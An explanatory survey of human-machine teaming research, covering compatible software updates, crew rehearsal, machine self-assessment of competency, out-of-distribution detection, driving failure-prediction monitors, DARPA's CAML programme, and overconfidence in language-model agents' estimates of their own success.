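Bansal and colleagues propose a score that makers can calculate before they release an update. It is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. When the researchers trained ordinary prediction software on a small set of data and then on a much larger one, the scores were often low. In one test on predicting deaths in hospital, the larger set made the software more accurate overall, but the new version got only 40 per cent of the old version's correct cases right.

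An update with a high score can still be unsafe. In the flood example, the old version was right in 900 cases. If it also made all the errors that remain in low sun, the new version is still right in 870 of those 900 cases, a score of almost 97 per cent. But all 30 new errors occur where the navigator doesn't look. Bansal and colleagues also define a stricter test for a particular user, which checks only whether the software is still right wherever that user trusts it. This is closer to what a crew needs to know, but to use it the maker has to find out where the crew trusts the software.

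Makers can also discourage new errors by adding a penalty during training whenever the new version fails on a case that the old version got right. A heavier penalty makes the update more compatible with what people have learned, but eventually reduces its accuracy. In the tests by Bansal and colleagues, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, so a moderate penalty looks worthwhile. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the update to each user, although the benefit varied a lot between users. This would also be awkward in a team, because the navigator and the photographer might then have different ideas about how the same drone behaves.

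Marvin's players saw the result of every decision immediately, and Marvin's errors followed a simple rule. Real operators often have neither advantage, so they would probably take longer to notice that the pattern of errors had changed. But a professional crew would usually know that there had been an update, and might be more careful for a while. Dubrow and Orvis (2019), in *Human-Machine Teaming*, point out that people who work closely with a machine can't always postpone an update, and may not learn what it changed or why.

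### Rehearsing again, or something cheaper

Marvin's players eventually learned the new pattern, and their scores settled again. The harm from an update is therefore partly temporary, but people learn by making mistakes. A rehearsal after the update lets them make those mistakes where they do little harm.

Flying the old rehearsal again may not be enough. In the flood example, the new errors turn up in 3 per cent of approaches. The crew would need about 100 approaches to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and few crews will get that much practice after every update. Even if the crew did see a single error under cloud, it might look like bad luck.

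Choosing the cases would be more efficient. The maker can run the old and new versions of the software on the same recorded missions and pick out the moments where they act differently. An instructor could then show the navigator ten approaches under cloud in which the old version detected the cables and the new one doesn't. This takes perhaps a quarter of an hour and directly addresses the expectation that is now wrong. The comparison should include changes that aren't errors, because a new and better route past a bridge can surprise her as much as a bad one.

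Makers could also offer short clips of the machine making its most critical decisions, where the wrong choice would do the most damage. For the flood drone, these might be when to turn for home, whether to fly under a bridge, and what to do when it loses sight of the ground. A person who has seen the drone handle a dozen such moments may predict it better than one who has watched it fly level for an hour. The clips need to include failures, because successes alone would teach the navigator to trust the drone everywhere. The instructor could also stop each clip just before the decision, ask her what the drone will do, and use her wrong answers to decide what to cover next.

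Such demonstrations are an efficient way to correct expectations, but they can't fully replace a rehearsal. Recorded missions cover only conditions that drones have already flown in, so if none has flown in smoke, the recordings won't show how the new version behaves there. Watching a clip also gives the navigator and the photographer no practice at dividing the work. If an update changes only how well the software detects cables, a demonstration is probably enough, but if it lets the software choose the order of the bridges, which used to be the navigator's job, the whole crew should fly the mission again together.

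## How does a machine estimate whether it can do its task?

Even a well-rehearsed crew has to decide on the day whether the drone can handle the wind, the light and the route. A machine's self-assessment, which is its estimate of how well it can do a given task in given conditions, should help with that decision. Some researchers call it competency, proficiency or self-confidence.

The machine also needs a standard to measure itself against, which a person or organisation normally has to set. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives examples such as an expected delivery time or an acceptable share of damaged goods. A drone that will probably photograph eight of ten bridges may be good enough for an insurance company but not for a rescue team. Standards can also cover how the machine does the job, so a delivery truck can arrive on time and still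 miss a standard by collecting police tickets on the way.

*Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems* (Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich, 2020) points out that proficiency depends on the goal, the system and the environment together. A change in any of them, not just the system, can make an old assessment wrong.

### Before, during and after the task

Israelsen and colleagues use the example of a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to steal them. Roadside sensors give the truck the gang's approximate location. A human dispatcher supervises the truck but knows little about its software.

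An estimate made before the truck leaves helps the dispatcher decide whether to send it or wait. The flood crew's navigator also has the most options at this stage, when she can change the route, wait for the wind to drop, or skip the bridge next to the power line. But the estimate relies on maps and forecasts that may be out of date by the time the drone arrives.

During the task, the machine can update its estimate to account for what it has encountered, such as a closed road. The operator can then decide whether to let it continue, help it or take over. The estimate has to come early enough for the operator to act on it. If the drone passes the last safe landing place before it calculates that its battery won't last, the navigator can do little.

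An assessment after the task helps people decide whether the machine needs new software or hardware before it goes out again. If the drone predicted a flight of 25 minutes and took 40, the navigator should find out why, even if every photograph is sharp.

*A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Competency Self-Assessments in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) reviews the many ways researchers have proposed to compute such estimates. Most of a designer's options fall under three approaches: simulating the task, watching for surprising measurements, and checking the assumptions behind the plan. All three work mainly before and during the task. Assessments afterwards mostly improve later estimates by showing how far off the prediction was.

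### Simulating the task many times

The most direct approach is for the machine to simulate the task using its own model of the world. Matthew Aitken developed an early version in a 2016 master's thesis at the University of Colorado. Israelsen, Ahmed and others made it part of a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence.

They designed the framework mainly for machines that plan with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of decisions under uncertainty. It lists the states the world can be in, the actions the machine can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action in each state. The machine looks for the plan with the highest expected value of

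U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In one version of the doughnut example, the truck loses 100 points for every step it spends on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches it, and it gains 1,000 when it arrives. The numbers are arbitrary, but they make the truck weigh a fast route against a safe one.

A machine that plans this way already has most of what it needs to simulate the task. Outcome assessment then takes four steps:

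1. A person chooses an outcome that matters, such as flight time, and a threshold that separates acceptable results from unacceptable ones.
2. The machine runs its plan many times in its model, with chance events varying from run to run.
3. It compares how far the good runs beat the threshold with how far the bad runs miss it.
4. It turns this comparison into a score or a phrase such as "good confidence".

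The number of simulated runs varies. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), a robot simulated each navigation task 100 times, and the researchers counted any total reward below zero as an undesirable outcome.

The comparison in step 3 is a ratio of two averages, which statisticians call partial moments. If z is the outcome of a run, measured so that more is better, and z* is the threshold, then

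upper partial moment = average of max(z − z*, 0)

lower partial moment = average of max(z* − z, 0)

Suppose the flood drone has to be back within 30 minutes and simulates its route ten times. Eight runs finish early, by a total of 27 minutes. The other two finish 3 and 14 minutes late, a total of 17. Dividing each total by the ten runs gives an upper moment of 2.7 and a lower moment of 1.7, and their ratio is about 1.6. A simple way to put this on a scale from 0 to 1 is to divide the upper moment by the sum of the two, which gives 0.61.

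This score depends on how late the failed runs were, so it differs from the probability of success. Eight of the ten runs met the deadline, so the simulated probability is 80 per cent. If the worst run had been only 1 minute late, the probability would still be 80 per cent, but the score would rise to 0.87. Counting a long delay as worse than a short one makes sense, but a navigator who sees "0.61" will probably read it as a 61 per cent chance of meeting the deadline.

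Reporting confidence in words avoids that mistake, but somebody has to decide where "good" begins. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, a later paper on the same framework, uses a scale from 0 to 1, with "good confidence" starting at 0.6. The 2022 study used a scale from −1 to 1, with "good" starting at 0.25. If the two scales differ only in their range, the drone's 0.61 corresponds to about 0.23 on the older one, which is only "fair". The same ten simulations could therefore produce different advice depending on which version the drone runs.

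Outcome assessment is only one of five factors in the framework, because a promising simulation can mislead for several reasons. The others are:

- Solver quality: how good the machine's plan is compared with the best plan or one that people trust. A truck with too little computing power may miss a safe route.
- Model quality: how well the machine's model matches the world.
- Alignment with the user's intent: whether the machine has understood what the person wants.
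- Past experience: how the machine did on similar tasks before.

Israelsen and colleagues worked out how to compute outcome assessment and solver quality, and tested both in simulated deliveries. They describe the other three factors as fundamentally harder. It is hard to see, for instance, how a drone could measure whether it has misunderstood an order, since it would have to check using the same understanding that may be wrong.

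Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, tested whether outcome scores help a robot choose between tasks. Their simulated robot had to deliver cargo to one of three places on a 50-by-50 grid. Craters damaged the robot, and dust disturbed its sensors and steering. When the robot knew where all the obstacles were, it made significantly more deliveries in 100 attempts by choosing the place with the highest score than by choosing at random.

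That shows the scores contain useful information, but random choice is easy to beat, and a simple rule such as choosing the route with the fewest craters might have done as well. The robot's model was also a copy of the simulated world, which made the test about as easy as possible.

### Noticing when the estimate is out of date

A score calculated before departure can become wrong within minutes. Conlon and colleagues have the machine repeat the simulations only when something surprising happens, because repeating them throughout the task takes a lot of computing.

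The surprise index measures how surprising an observation is under the machine's model. It is the sum of the probabilities of all outcomes no more likely than the one the machine observed. A value near 0 means the observation was very surprising, and a value near 1 means it was ordinary.

For example, suppose the drone searches a flooded area that its software divides into cells. Its model predicts how many cells it will cover in the next minute:

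| Cells covered | Probability | Surprise index if observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.10, the drone makes a new estimate if it covers no cells in a minute but not if it covers one.

The formula in the 2023 paper is slightly different. It counts only outcomes that are strictly less likely than the observed one:

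SI(e) = ∫ p(E) dE, over all E with p(E) < p(e)

The choice of version makes no practical difference for a continuous quantity such as position, because any exact value has a negligible probability. It can matter a lot for whole numbers. Under the strict version, covering one cell gives an index of 0.05 instead of 0.20, so one slow minute would also trigger a new estimate. If an engineer copies a threshold from one version to the other, the machine will make new estimates more or less often than intended.

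The full method, event-triggered outcome assessment, works like this:

1. Before the task, the machine simulates it many times. It stores the range of values it expects at each moment, computes its first score and reports it.
2. At each moment during the task, it measures a few quantities that the designer has chosen, such as its position, and computes the surprise index of each.
3. If the lowest index is at or below the threshold, it simulates the rest of the task from its present state. It then replaces the stored predictions and reports a new score.
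4. Otherwise it carries on with the old score.

In the delivery test, the robot monitored the number of craters and dust zones within ten squares, with a threshold of 0.05. When the researchers moved the obstacles at the tenth step without updating the robot's map, the robot that could reassess made significantly more deliveries than a robot that kept its first choice, and also more than a robot that chose at random. It could usually react before it hit anything, because it detected the unexpected craters from a distance.

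Conlon and colleagues also tested whether the score changes with the difficulty of the task. In some runs they added obstacles partway through and later removed them, and in others they did the reverse. Over 100 runs of each kind, confidence fell when the task became harder and rose when it became easier. This is useful for a crew because a rise in confidence can change a decision too. If the wind drops, the navigator may be able to add a bridge she had left out.

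The delivery test doesn't show that the surprise index is the best trigger. The robot that did worse never reassessed its options, so part of the advantage may come from reconsidering the route halfway. A robot that reassessed every ten steps would have been a fairer comparison.

### What the trigger saves

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* measured how much computing the trigger saves. A small wheeled robot had to cross a 4-by-10-metre area, and its score reflected its confidence in arriving within 60 seconds. Each full estimate required ten runs of a detailed simulator and took about 46 seconds on average, while checking the surprise index took 0.003 seconds. Over a one-minute drive, making a full estimate every second would take about 46 minutes of computing, while checking the index every second would take about a fifth of a second.

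The researchers tried seven thresholds between 0 and 1 in simulation. With a threshold of 0, the robot never updated its first estimate, and with a threshold of 1, it updated constantly. Higher thresholds made the score more accurate (the correlation between threshold and error was −0.75) but increased the share of the task spent computing (its correlation with threshold was 0.86).

The researchers judged accuracy by comparing the score with what the same method would have produced if the robot had run it at every step. This comparison shows that occasional estimates can replace constant ones, but it doesn't test whether either matches the robot's real chance of success. The researchers also left the time spent on assessment out of the driving time. On a real mission, a drone would have to hover for those 46 seconds or keep flying with an estimate that is already in doubt.

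The check did respond to real surprises. In 20 drives per condition, the index was significantly lower on average when the robot met sandbags or a cardboard box missing from its model than when the model included the sandbags. The simulated version gave similar results. The robot could identify each obstacle exactly by its tag, but a drone over a flooded river can't count on obstacles being tagged.

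Lowering the threshold reduces false triggers but makes the robot slower to notice a real change. Even if the model is exactly right, a continuous measurement has a 5 per cent chance of falling below a threshold of 0.05. A robot that watches three independent quantities with this threshold has about a 14 per cent chance of a false trigger at each check.

The model's predictions can also be too narrow. If ten simulated drives all end within a few centimetres of each other, an ordinary wobble will look nearly impossible, so the researchers set a minimum spread of 1 metre in each position. If the position follows a normal distribution with that spread, the robot has to be about 1.6 metres from its predicted position before the index falls to 0.10, which is a large distance in a space 4 metres wide.

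For some models, a machine can compute the surprise index with an exact formula. Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023) derived one in *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* for measurements that follow a joint normal distribution. They applied it to a simulated spacecraft whose software had learned to steer by trial and error. The index indicated how well the spacecraft kept to its required orbit.

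### Checking the assumptions behind the plan

The surprise index can show that something is wrong, but not what. It also requires a model that can predict each moment of the task. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) starts instead with the assumptions that engineers made when they wrote the robot's software.

One test robot had to drive to its charger in a simulated maze, guided by an overhead camera. The mapping software assumed that the robot was blue, the charger was red and nothing else had those colours. The route planner assumed that nothing else in the maze moved. The steering software assumed that the robot went straight when told to. If any of these assumptions is false, the robot may fail even though each part of the software does what its programmers intended.

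The engineers write a small program, called an alignment checker, for each assumption they can check. They also write a few progress checkers, which measure how the task is going, such as how much of the distance the robot has covered. Progress checkers can help catch problems with assumptions that nobody listed or could check. Cao and colleagues did not find a practical way to detect a badly calibrated camera during a task, so one of their robots had no alignment checker for that.

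The robot smooths the results of the alignment checkers slightly, to reduce noise:

smoothed value = 0.3 × previous smoothed value + 0.7 × new result

With these numbers, a single false alarm almost disappears after three more normal readings, while a lasting problem shows up almost immediately.

The robot then estimates how long the task will take:

expected total time = time so far + planned remaining time × η

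The planned remaining time is the planner's estimate of the time left if all its assumptions hold. The robot multiplies this estimate by a factor η (eta) to correct it for the checkers' results. To learn η, the robot needs records of past runs, including runs that went badly. At any moment in a finished run, the correct η is the actual remaining time divided by the planned remaining time. During a new task, the robot estimates η from the past moments whose checker results most resemble the present ones, giving the closest matches the most weight.

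Suppose the flood drone has flown for 10 minutes, its planner expects 12 more, and the deadline is 30 minutes. Its three closest matches come from earlier flights in gusty wind:

| Match | Weight | η | Expected total time | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.2 | 24.4 minutes | Yes |
| B | 0.3 | 1.5 | 28 minutes | Yes |
| C | 0.2 | 2.0 | 34 minutes | No |

The matches that predict success have a combined weight of 0.8, so the drone reports an 80 per cent probability of finishing in time. Unlike the outcome score, this number is meant as a probability. The drone can also show the navigator the three flights that the estimate comes from.

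### How well assumption checking works

Cao and colleagues tested the method on the maze robot, a robot moving through a simplified grid, and a real robot arm arranging nine coloured blocks on a table. In the charger task, the number of violated assumptions predicted performance well. In four mazes, it correlated with the time the robot needed at 0.78 to 0.89.

In all three tasks, the method could separate successful runs from failures well by halfway through the allotted time. The alignment checkers were useful much earlier than the progress checkers, especially in the charger and block tasks. In those two tasks, an overhead camera showed the robot everything from the start, so it could detect a violated assumption before the violation did any harm. The grid robot could sense only its immediate surroundings and needed longer. A drone flying along a river is more like the grid robot, so its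 early estimates will probably be less reliable than the results with an overhead camera suggest.

The two kinds of checker also react differently to sudden changes. When the researchers degraded the camera image after 60 seconds, estimates based on alignment checkers dropped immediately. Those based only on progress stayed high for a long time because the robot had done well until then. In one run on the grid, however, progress checkers were better. When new walls appeared, the alignment estimate dipped for two steps, then recovered as the robot kept getting closer to its goal. The robot then began hitting walls, but no alignment checker covered collisions, so the estimate took several more steps to fall. A progress checker that counted collisions reacted much faster. The combined estimate was the best in that run.

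The method takes a lot of work to build. The software that drove the robot to its charger took about 1,100 lines of code, and the self-assessment took more than 2,700. Designers can avoid some of this work because one broken assumption often sets off several checkers. In the charger task, the checkers for the sensors alone did nearly as well as the full set. But overlap is also useful. In one run with the blocks, a slight change in the lighting set off the checkers for brightness and for the state of the table. Other checkers showed that all the blocks were still visible, so the robot continued to predict success, and it finished in just under a minute.

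Software agents might eventually write some of the checks. *iAm.md* (2026) gives a document about a robot to the agent that programs it, and the agent turns its assessments into checks that it can run. When a check fails, the agent revises it and keeps the new version for later tasks. With the document, the agent completed its first task in about 50 minutes and succeeded in four of ten attempts to grasp an object. Without it, the agent had not finished after almost 110 minutes and had failed in all 19 attempts. Each condition appears to have been tried only once, so the result only hints that the approach could reduce the work.

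Cao and colleagues' method also covers only one robot at a time. *Model Proficiency in Centralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) examines self-assessment for a team of machines under central control but leaves teams without a central controller to future work.

### Estimating whether the estimate is right

A machine can separate successful runs from failures fairly well and still report misleading probabilities. If it gives every successful run a 60 per cent chance of success and every failure 55 per cent, it ranks them perfectly, but an operator would learn very little from the numbers. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich therefore measured both ranking and calibration in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (2023). The ranking score is the chance that the method places a random success above a random failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error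 is the average gap between the probabilities a machine reports and how often the predicted events occur.

In the block task, the original method had a calibration error of 24 per cent, so when the machine reported a 70 per cent chance of success, the true chance could easily have been 46 or 94 per cent.

The paper adds a second program that predicts whether the first estimate is right. It uses four pieces of information:

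- how different the present situation is from the most similar past ones
- how sure the first estimate is
- how much of the expected total time has passed
- how much of the task the robot has completed

The second program learns from another set of past runs how these relate to correct and incorrect predictions. It combines many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions.

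| | Charger: ranking | Charger: calibration error | Blocks: ranking | Blocks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| First estimate, with more past data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Second estimate | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

Calibration improved substantially, but it improved about as much with simpler corrections, which only adjust the reported probability according to how often similar reports were right in the past.

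The ranking scores are harder to compare than the paper suggests, because the first measures how well an estimate separates successes from failures, while the second measures how well an estimate separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. The researchers leave how to combine the two estimates to future work. One way would be to treat a prediction of failure that is probably wrong as a prediction of success, and test whether this improves on the first estimate.

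The data are also snapshots taken during runs, and snapshots a second apart look very similar. If the training and test data both contain snapshots from the same run, the scores are too high.

In the block task, leaving out the first estimate's own confidence lowered the second program's ranking score only from 0.948 to 0.941, while leaving out the distance to past situations lowered it to 0.912. So knowing how familiar the situation was helped more than knowing how confident the robot was. A drone that reports its confidence should probably also report how many similar flights it has on record.

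### Choosing between the methods

| | Outcome assessment | Surprise-triggered reassessment | Assumption checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What designers must supply | A model that can simulate the task, and a threshold for success | The same, plus the quantities to watch and a threshold for surprise | A list of assumptions, a checker for most of them, a planner's time estimate, and records of good and bad runs |
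| Computing during the task | None, unless the machine repeats it | Very little per check, a lot for each new estimate | Little, but a lot of programming beforehand |
| What it can register | Difficulties that the model already includes | Any watched quantity that departs from the model, whatever the cause | Broken assumptions that have a checker, and slow progress from any cause |

A designer with a good simulator and few records of past failures would do best with surprise-triggered reassessment. Assumption checking suits a machine whose engineers know its software well and can let it fail in tests. A drone could use both, with the surprise index serving as one more checker.

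The flood crew's earlier troubles show how much depends on what the designers chose to watch. If smoke slows the drone, both the surprise index and a progress checker will notice, even if nobody thought of smoke. (Whether the new estimate is then any good is less certain, because the model may contain no smoke either.)

The stuck height sensor is harder to catch. Its reading exactly matches the predicted height, so the surprise index for height is close to 1. The designers would have needed to have the drone monitor motor power as well, or write a checker that compares the height reading with the size of the rooftops in the picture.

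Software updates are a particular problem for assumption checking because the past runs come from the old version. If the new software lets the drone fly faster in gusts, the drone will keep predicting delays that no longer happen until it has collected enough new flights.

None of the methods would have warned the navigator when the drone turned for home at 45 per cent battery. The turn was correct and the drone's own model predicted it, so the flight was going to plan by every measure these methods use. The drone could recognise that a teammate is about to be surprised only if it had a model of what she expects, and none of the methods includes one.

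## Is the machine's estimate right when the situation is new?

A machine estimates its chance of success from a model or from records of earlier runs, so the estimate is least reliable in conditions that neither covers, such as a first flight in smoke. The navigator also needs the estimate most in those conditions. In *phepy*, Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2025) warn that a learned model can make errors of any size on inputs unlike its training data.

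Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their framework. A person sets the standard, so the machine can't change it, but the evidence that the machine will meet the standard comes largely from its own model of the task. They compare the danger to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who lack a skill also lack the knowledge to see that they lack it.

Suppose smoke drifts across the next bridge. The drone may detect that its pictures differ from its training data and warn the navigator. It may miss the difference and keep reporting a 90 per cent chance of success. Or it may detect the difference but wrongly estimate the danger, and turn back from harmless haze or fly through smoke that hides a cable. Better detection of unfamiliar conditions helps the drone notice smoke it would have missed, but not determine whether that smoke is dangerous.

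### How software detects unfamiliar inputs

Engineers call an input "out of distribution" when it differs from the data the software learned from. There are several common ways to detect one:

- Confidence: software that labels pictures gives each possible label a score, and a low top score suggests an unfamiliar picture.
- Disagreement: engineers train several versions of the software and treat disagreement between them as a warning. A cheaper variant switches off random parts of one network and compares the answers.
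- Reconstruction: a program learns to compress and rebuild familiar pictures. If it rebuilds a new picture badly, the picture is probably unfamiliar.
- Distance: the software measures how far the new input lies from its training data.

A simple distance measure for the flood drone might use the brightness and contrast of each picture. Let a and b be the number of standard deviations by which they differ from their averages, and ρ the correlation between them. The distance D, known as the Mahalanobis distance, is then given by

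D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

In the training pictures, brighter scenes nearly always had more contrast, so ρ is 0.9. A sunny picture that is one standard deviation above average in both has a distance of about 1.0. A picture with pale smoke that is one standard deviation above average in brightness but one below in contrast has a distance of about 4.5. A drone with a threshold of 3 would flag the smoky picture because the combination is unusual, even though neither value is unusual by itself.

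Real systems usually measure distance across many features that a neural network has learned. The network learns features that help with its original task, so if contrast never helped it find bridges, its features may barely distinguish smoke from sunshine. The other methods have similar weaknesses. A low confidence score may only mean that two familiar labels are hard to tell apart, and several versions of the software can give the same wrong answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a broad criticism along these lines.

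### Tuning for the wrong surprises

Developers also have to choose the detector's settings, usually by testing it on a collection of inputs that stand in for unfamiliar ones. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, show that performance can vary greatly with the collection chosen. They add that real unfamiliar inputs are often "unknown unknowns", which the collection may not resemble. An engineer who tunes the drone's detector on fog and rain may get excellent scores on both but learn little about how it handles smoke. Mondal and colleagues propose baseline methods for tuning without such a collection.

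Test scores can also be misleading. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) traces an inflated gain in detection to software that identified which collection an input came from rather than whether the input was new. This can easily happen when two collections of pictures come from different cameras, because a detector can then pass the test by telling the cameras apart.

Krumbiegel and colleagues suggest tests simple enough to draw. They check whether a detector can learn a straight-line relationship, a curved one, and a thin band of familiar inputs in a space with many dimensions. A detector that fails these tests is unlikely to cope with a harder case such as a river in smoke, but passing them is little evidence that it would.

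### Unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

A drone may never have seen a pink bridge, but the paint doesn't affect its flight. It may also have seen hundreds of bridges in low sun and still miss the cables on the next one. For this reason, *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) follows an earlier recommendation to judge monitors by whether they detect wrong outputs rather than changes in conditions.

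*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested monitors for VAD, a program that plans a car's path from camera images. By one definition, a plan failed if it strayed more than 2 metres on average from a human expert's path over three seconds, or if it would hit another road user whom the expert avoided. The novelty of the camera images was almost useless for predicting these failures, but a monitor trained on examples of failure predicted them well from the planner's internal data.

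That success depended on the definition of failure. When the researchers instead counted a plan as a failure if it ended more than 1 metre to the side of the expert's path, a simpler monitor that used only the car's motion, the planned path and the driving command did better. For errors in the car's heading, the command alone gave a ranking score of 0.795, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. A monitor can therefore score well by learning that turns are hard, without predicting which turns will go wrong.

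### Predicting a car's failure seconds ahead

If novelty is a poor guide to danger, engineers can train a monitor on past failures. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion of State and Camera Information* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor of this kind, built with 14 hours of automated driving data from BMW. One model used camera images to recognise difficult places, such as crowded intersections, and another used data on the car's state to detect sudden braking or swerving. The average of their estimates predicted failures seven seconds ahead with more than 85 per cent accuracy, at a false-positive rate of 20 per cent.

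Seven seconds is a useful warning, but a false-positive rate of 20 per cent is high when failures are rare. Suppose the flood drone checks itself 1,000 times and 10 of those checks come shortly before a failure. If the monitor catches 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the other 990, it raises 9 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so only about 4 per cent of its alarms are correct.

The BMW monitor is also designed for problems that recur. It can recognise only situations that it has seen before, according to TUM (2021), the Munich university where the researchers worked. Each new failure on a test drive becomes a training example that every car in the fleet can learn from, which helps cars that meet the same hazard later but not the first car to meet it.

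Measuring disagreement between models doesn't require examples of failure, so in principle it can respond to something new. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) tested this approach and the variant that switches off random parts of a network. In a driving simulator with more than 250 failures, the two methods forecast most failures several seconds ahead. The best version scored 94 per cent on a measure that penalises missed failures more heavily than false alarms. But when Xiong and colleagues tried the switching-off variant, which needs less computing, on another driving program, its ranking score was 0.64 on recorded traffic and 0.50, no better than guessing, in a more realistic simulator.

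Their own monitor learned from paths that four driving programs planned in recorded city traffic. It had to predict when a planned path would come within about a metre of another road user in the next three seconds. With one false alarm every two minutes, it caught roughly a third to a half of these episodes, depending on the program. The episodes occurred every 26 to 45 seconds, far more often than they would with any car on sale. The 50 minutes of test driving were also too short to measure a rate as low as one false alarm an hour.

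*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did measure that rate, in recordings of everyday driving. The benchmark contains 162 hours from 150 drivers, who took over from their driver-assistance systems about 11 times an hour. The best model caught 28 per cent of takeovers when it was given the driver's steering and pedal inputs. When the researchers withheld those inputs and ended each recording at least a second before the driver acted, no model caught more than 2 per cent.

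| | What the monitor predicts | Share caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | A planned path too close to another road user | 34–54% | One every 2 minutes |
| Xiong and colleagues | The same | 71–84% | One every 30 seconds |
| Wang and colleagues, driver's inputs visible | The driver takes over | 28% | One an hour |
| Wang and colleagues, driver's inputs hidden | The driver takes over | At most 2% | One an hour |

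Drivers started 92.5 per cent of the takeovers themselves, and some presumably wanted to leave the motorway, so a takeover doesn't always mean the car failed. The 2 per cent shows that these models can't predict what drivers will do, but it is weaker evidence that they couldn't predict the car's mistakes.

A poor monitor can still prevent accidents if the response is quick and causes little disruption. In simulated emergencies, Xiong and colleagues had the car brake to a standstill whenever the monitor predicted a high risk, and the collision rate fell from 64 to 24 per cent. Unnecessary stops mattered little there because the simulator staged only dangerous situations, but they would matter a good deal on a busy road.

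At the same false-positive rate, the monitor was also more likely to miss a collision when the planner had not detected the other object. The planner had failed to detect the object in 11 to 21 per cent of the collisions in the recorded traffic.

### What became of DARPA's programme

DARPA (2019) announced a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) because autonomous systems could not alert their operators when a change in weather or lighting affected their competence. According to DARPA's *CAML* page, the aim was for a machine to identify what it had learned, under which conditions it had learned it, which strategies it was using and where those strategies applied. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence (AI)* describes a plan for three years of research, then one year of demonstrations.

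BAE Systems, one of the contractors, delivered its first software in July 2020. Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software* quotes the company's claim that this version could detect when a system encountered a new environment it had not been trained for.

*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) reports BAE's results from the programme's second year. A neural network estimated the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car, which had to manoeuvre if anything came within 8 metres. The researchers generated 80,000 images in conditions including rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of the images. A second system learned which conditions affected the network's accuracy and its "strategy", the pattern of activity inside it. If a pattern that normally occurred only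 in sunshine appeared at night, the network's distance estimate was probably suspect.

| Measure | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether the system identifies the conditions that affect competence | Over 95% |
| Correctness | Whether it predicts the network's strategy | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for a range of likely ones |
| Fidelity | Whether its performance estimates are accurate | 80% with a simple summary of the conditions, 99% with full detail |
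| Reliability | Whether the machine meets the operator's requirements | No figure given |

These are high scores, but Planer and Sierchio report no test on a condition left out of the training. The results show that software can learn which known conditions harm a network's performance, but not that it would recognise a new one, such as smoke. The researchers could run a better test fairly easily by removing every snow picture from the training set and seeing what the system reported when it snowed.

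DARPA also helped fund *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021), which did test a robot in new places. The robot predicted where its vision would make mistakes, planned its route accordingly and updated its predictions as it went. It had over 80 per cent fewer navigation failures than the best comparable planners that made no such predictions. This is encouraging, although a new building may present the same kinds of problems as a familiar one, such as glass doors and shiny floors.

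DARPA now lists the programme as complete and no longer maintains its page. Planer and Sierchio wrote that BAE's research was continuing, with a focus on reliability and on control of drone swarms.

### Asking a language-model agent

An agent built on a language model needs no special self-assessment software, because its user can ask it how likely it is to succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected such estimates for 100 programming tasks, most of which required changes to several files. After an agent had finished a task, a second agent using the same model estimated the chance that the work was correct. The second agent could read the code but not run it.

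| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 38 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 55 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 34 points |

Making the estimates before the work began did not fix the problem. Gemini's estimates at that stage averaged 99 per cent. The earlier estimates separated successes from failures slightly better than the later ones, with ranking scores of 0.53 to 0.64 compared with 0.51 to 0.58, but the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a likely reason is that a finished solution looks plausible even when it is wrong.

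The estimates usually fell as the work went on. Claude's fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at three quarters, which was below its true success rate. But the estimates fell by almost the same amount on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, so a user who stopped the agent when its estimate dropped would have stopped tasks that were going to succeed as well as ones that were going to fail.

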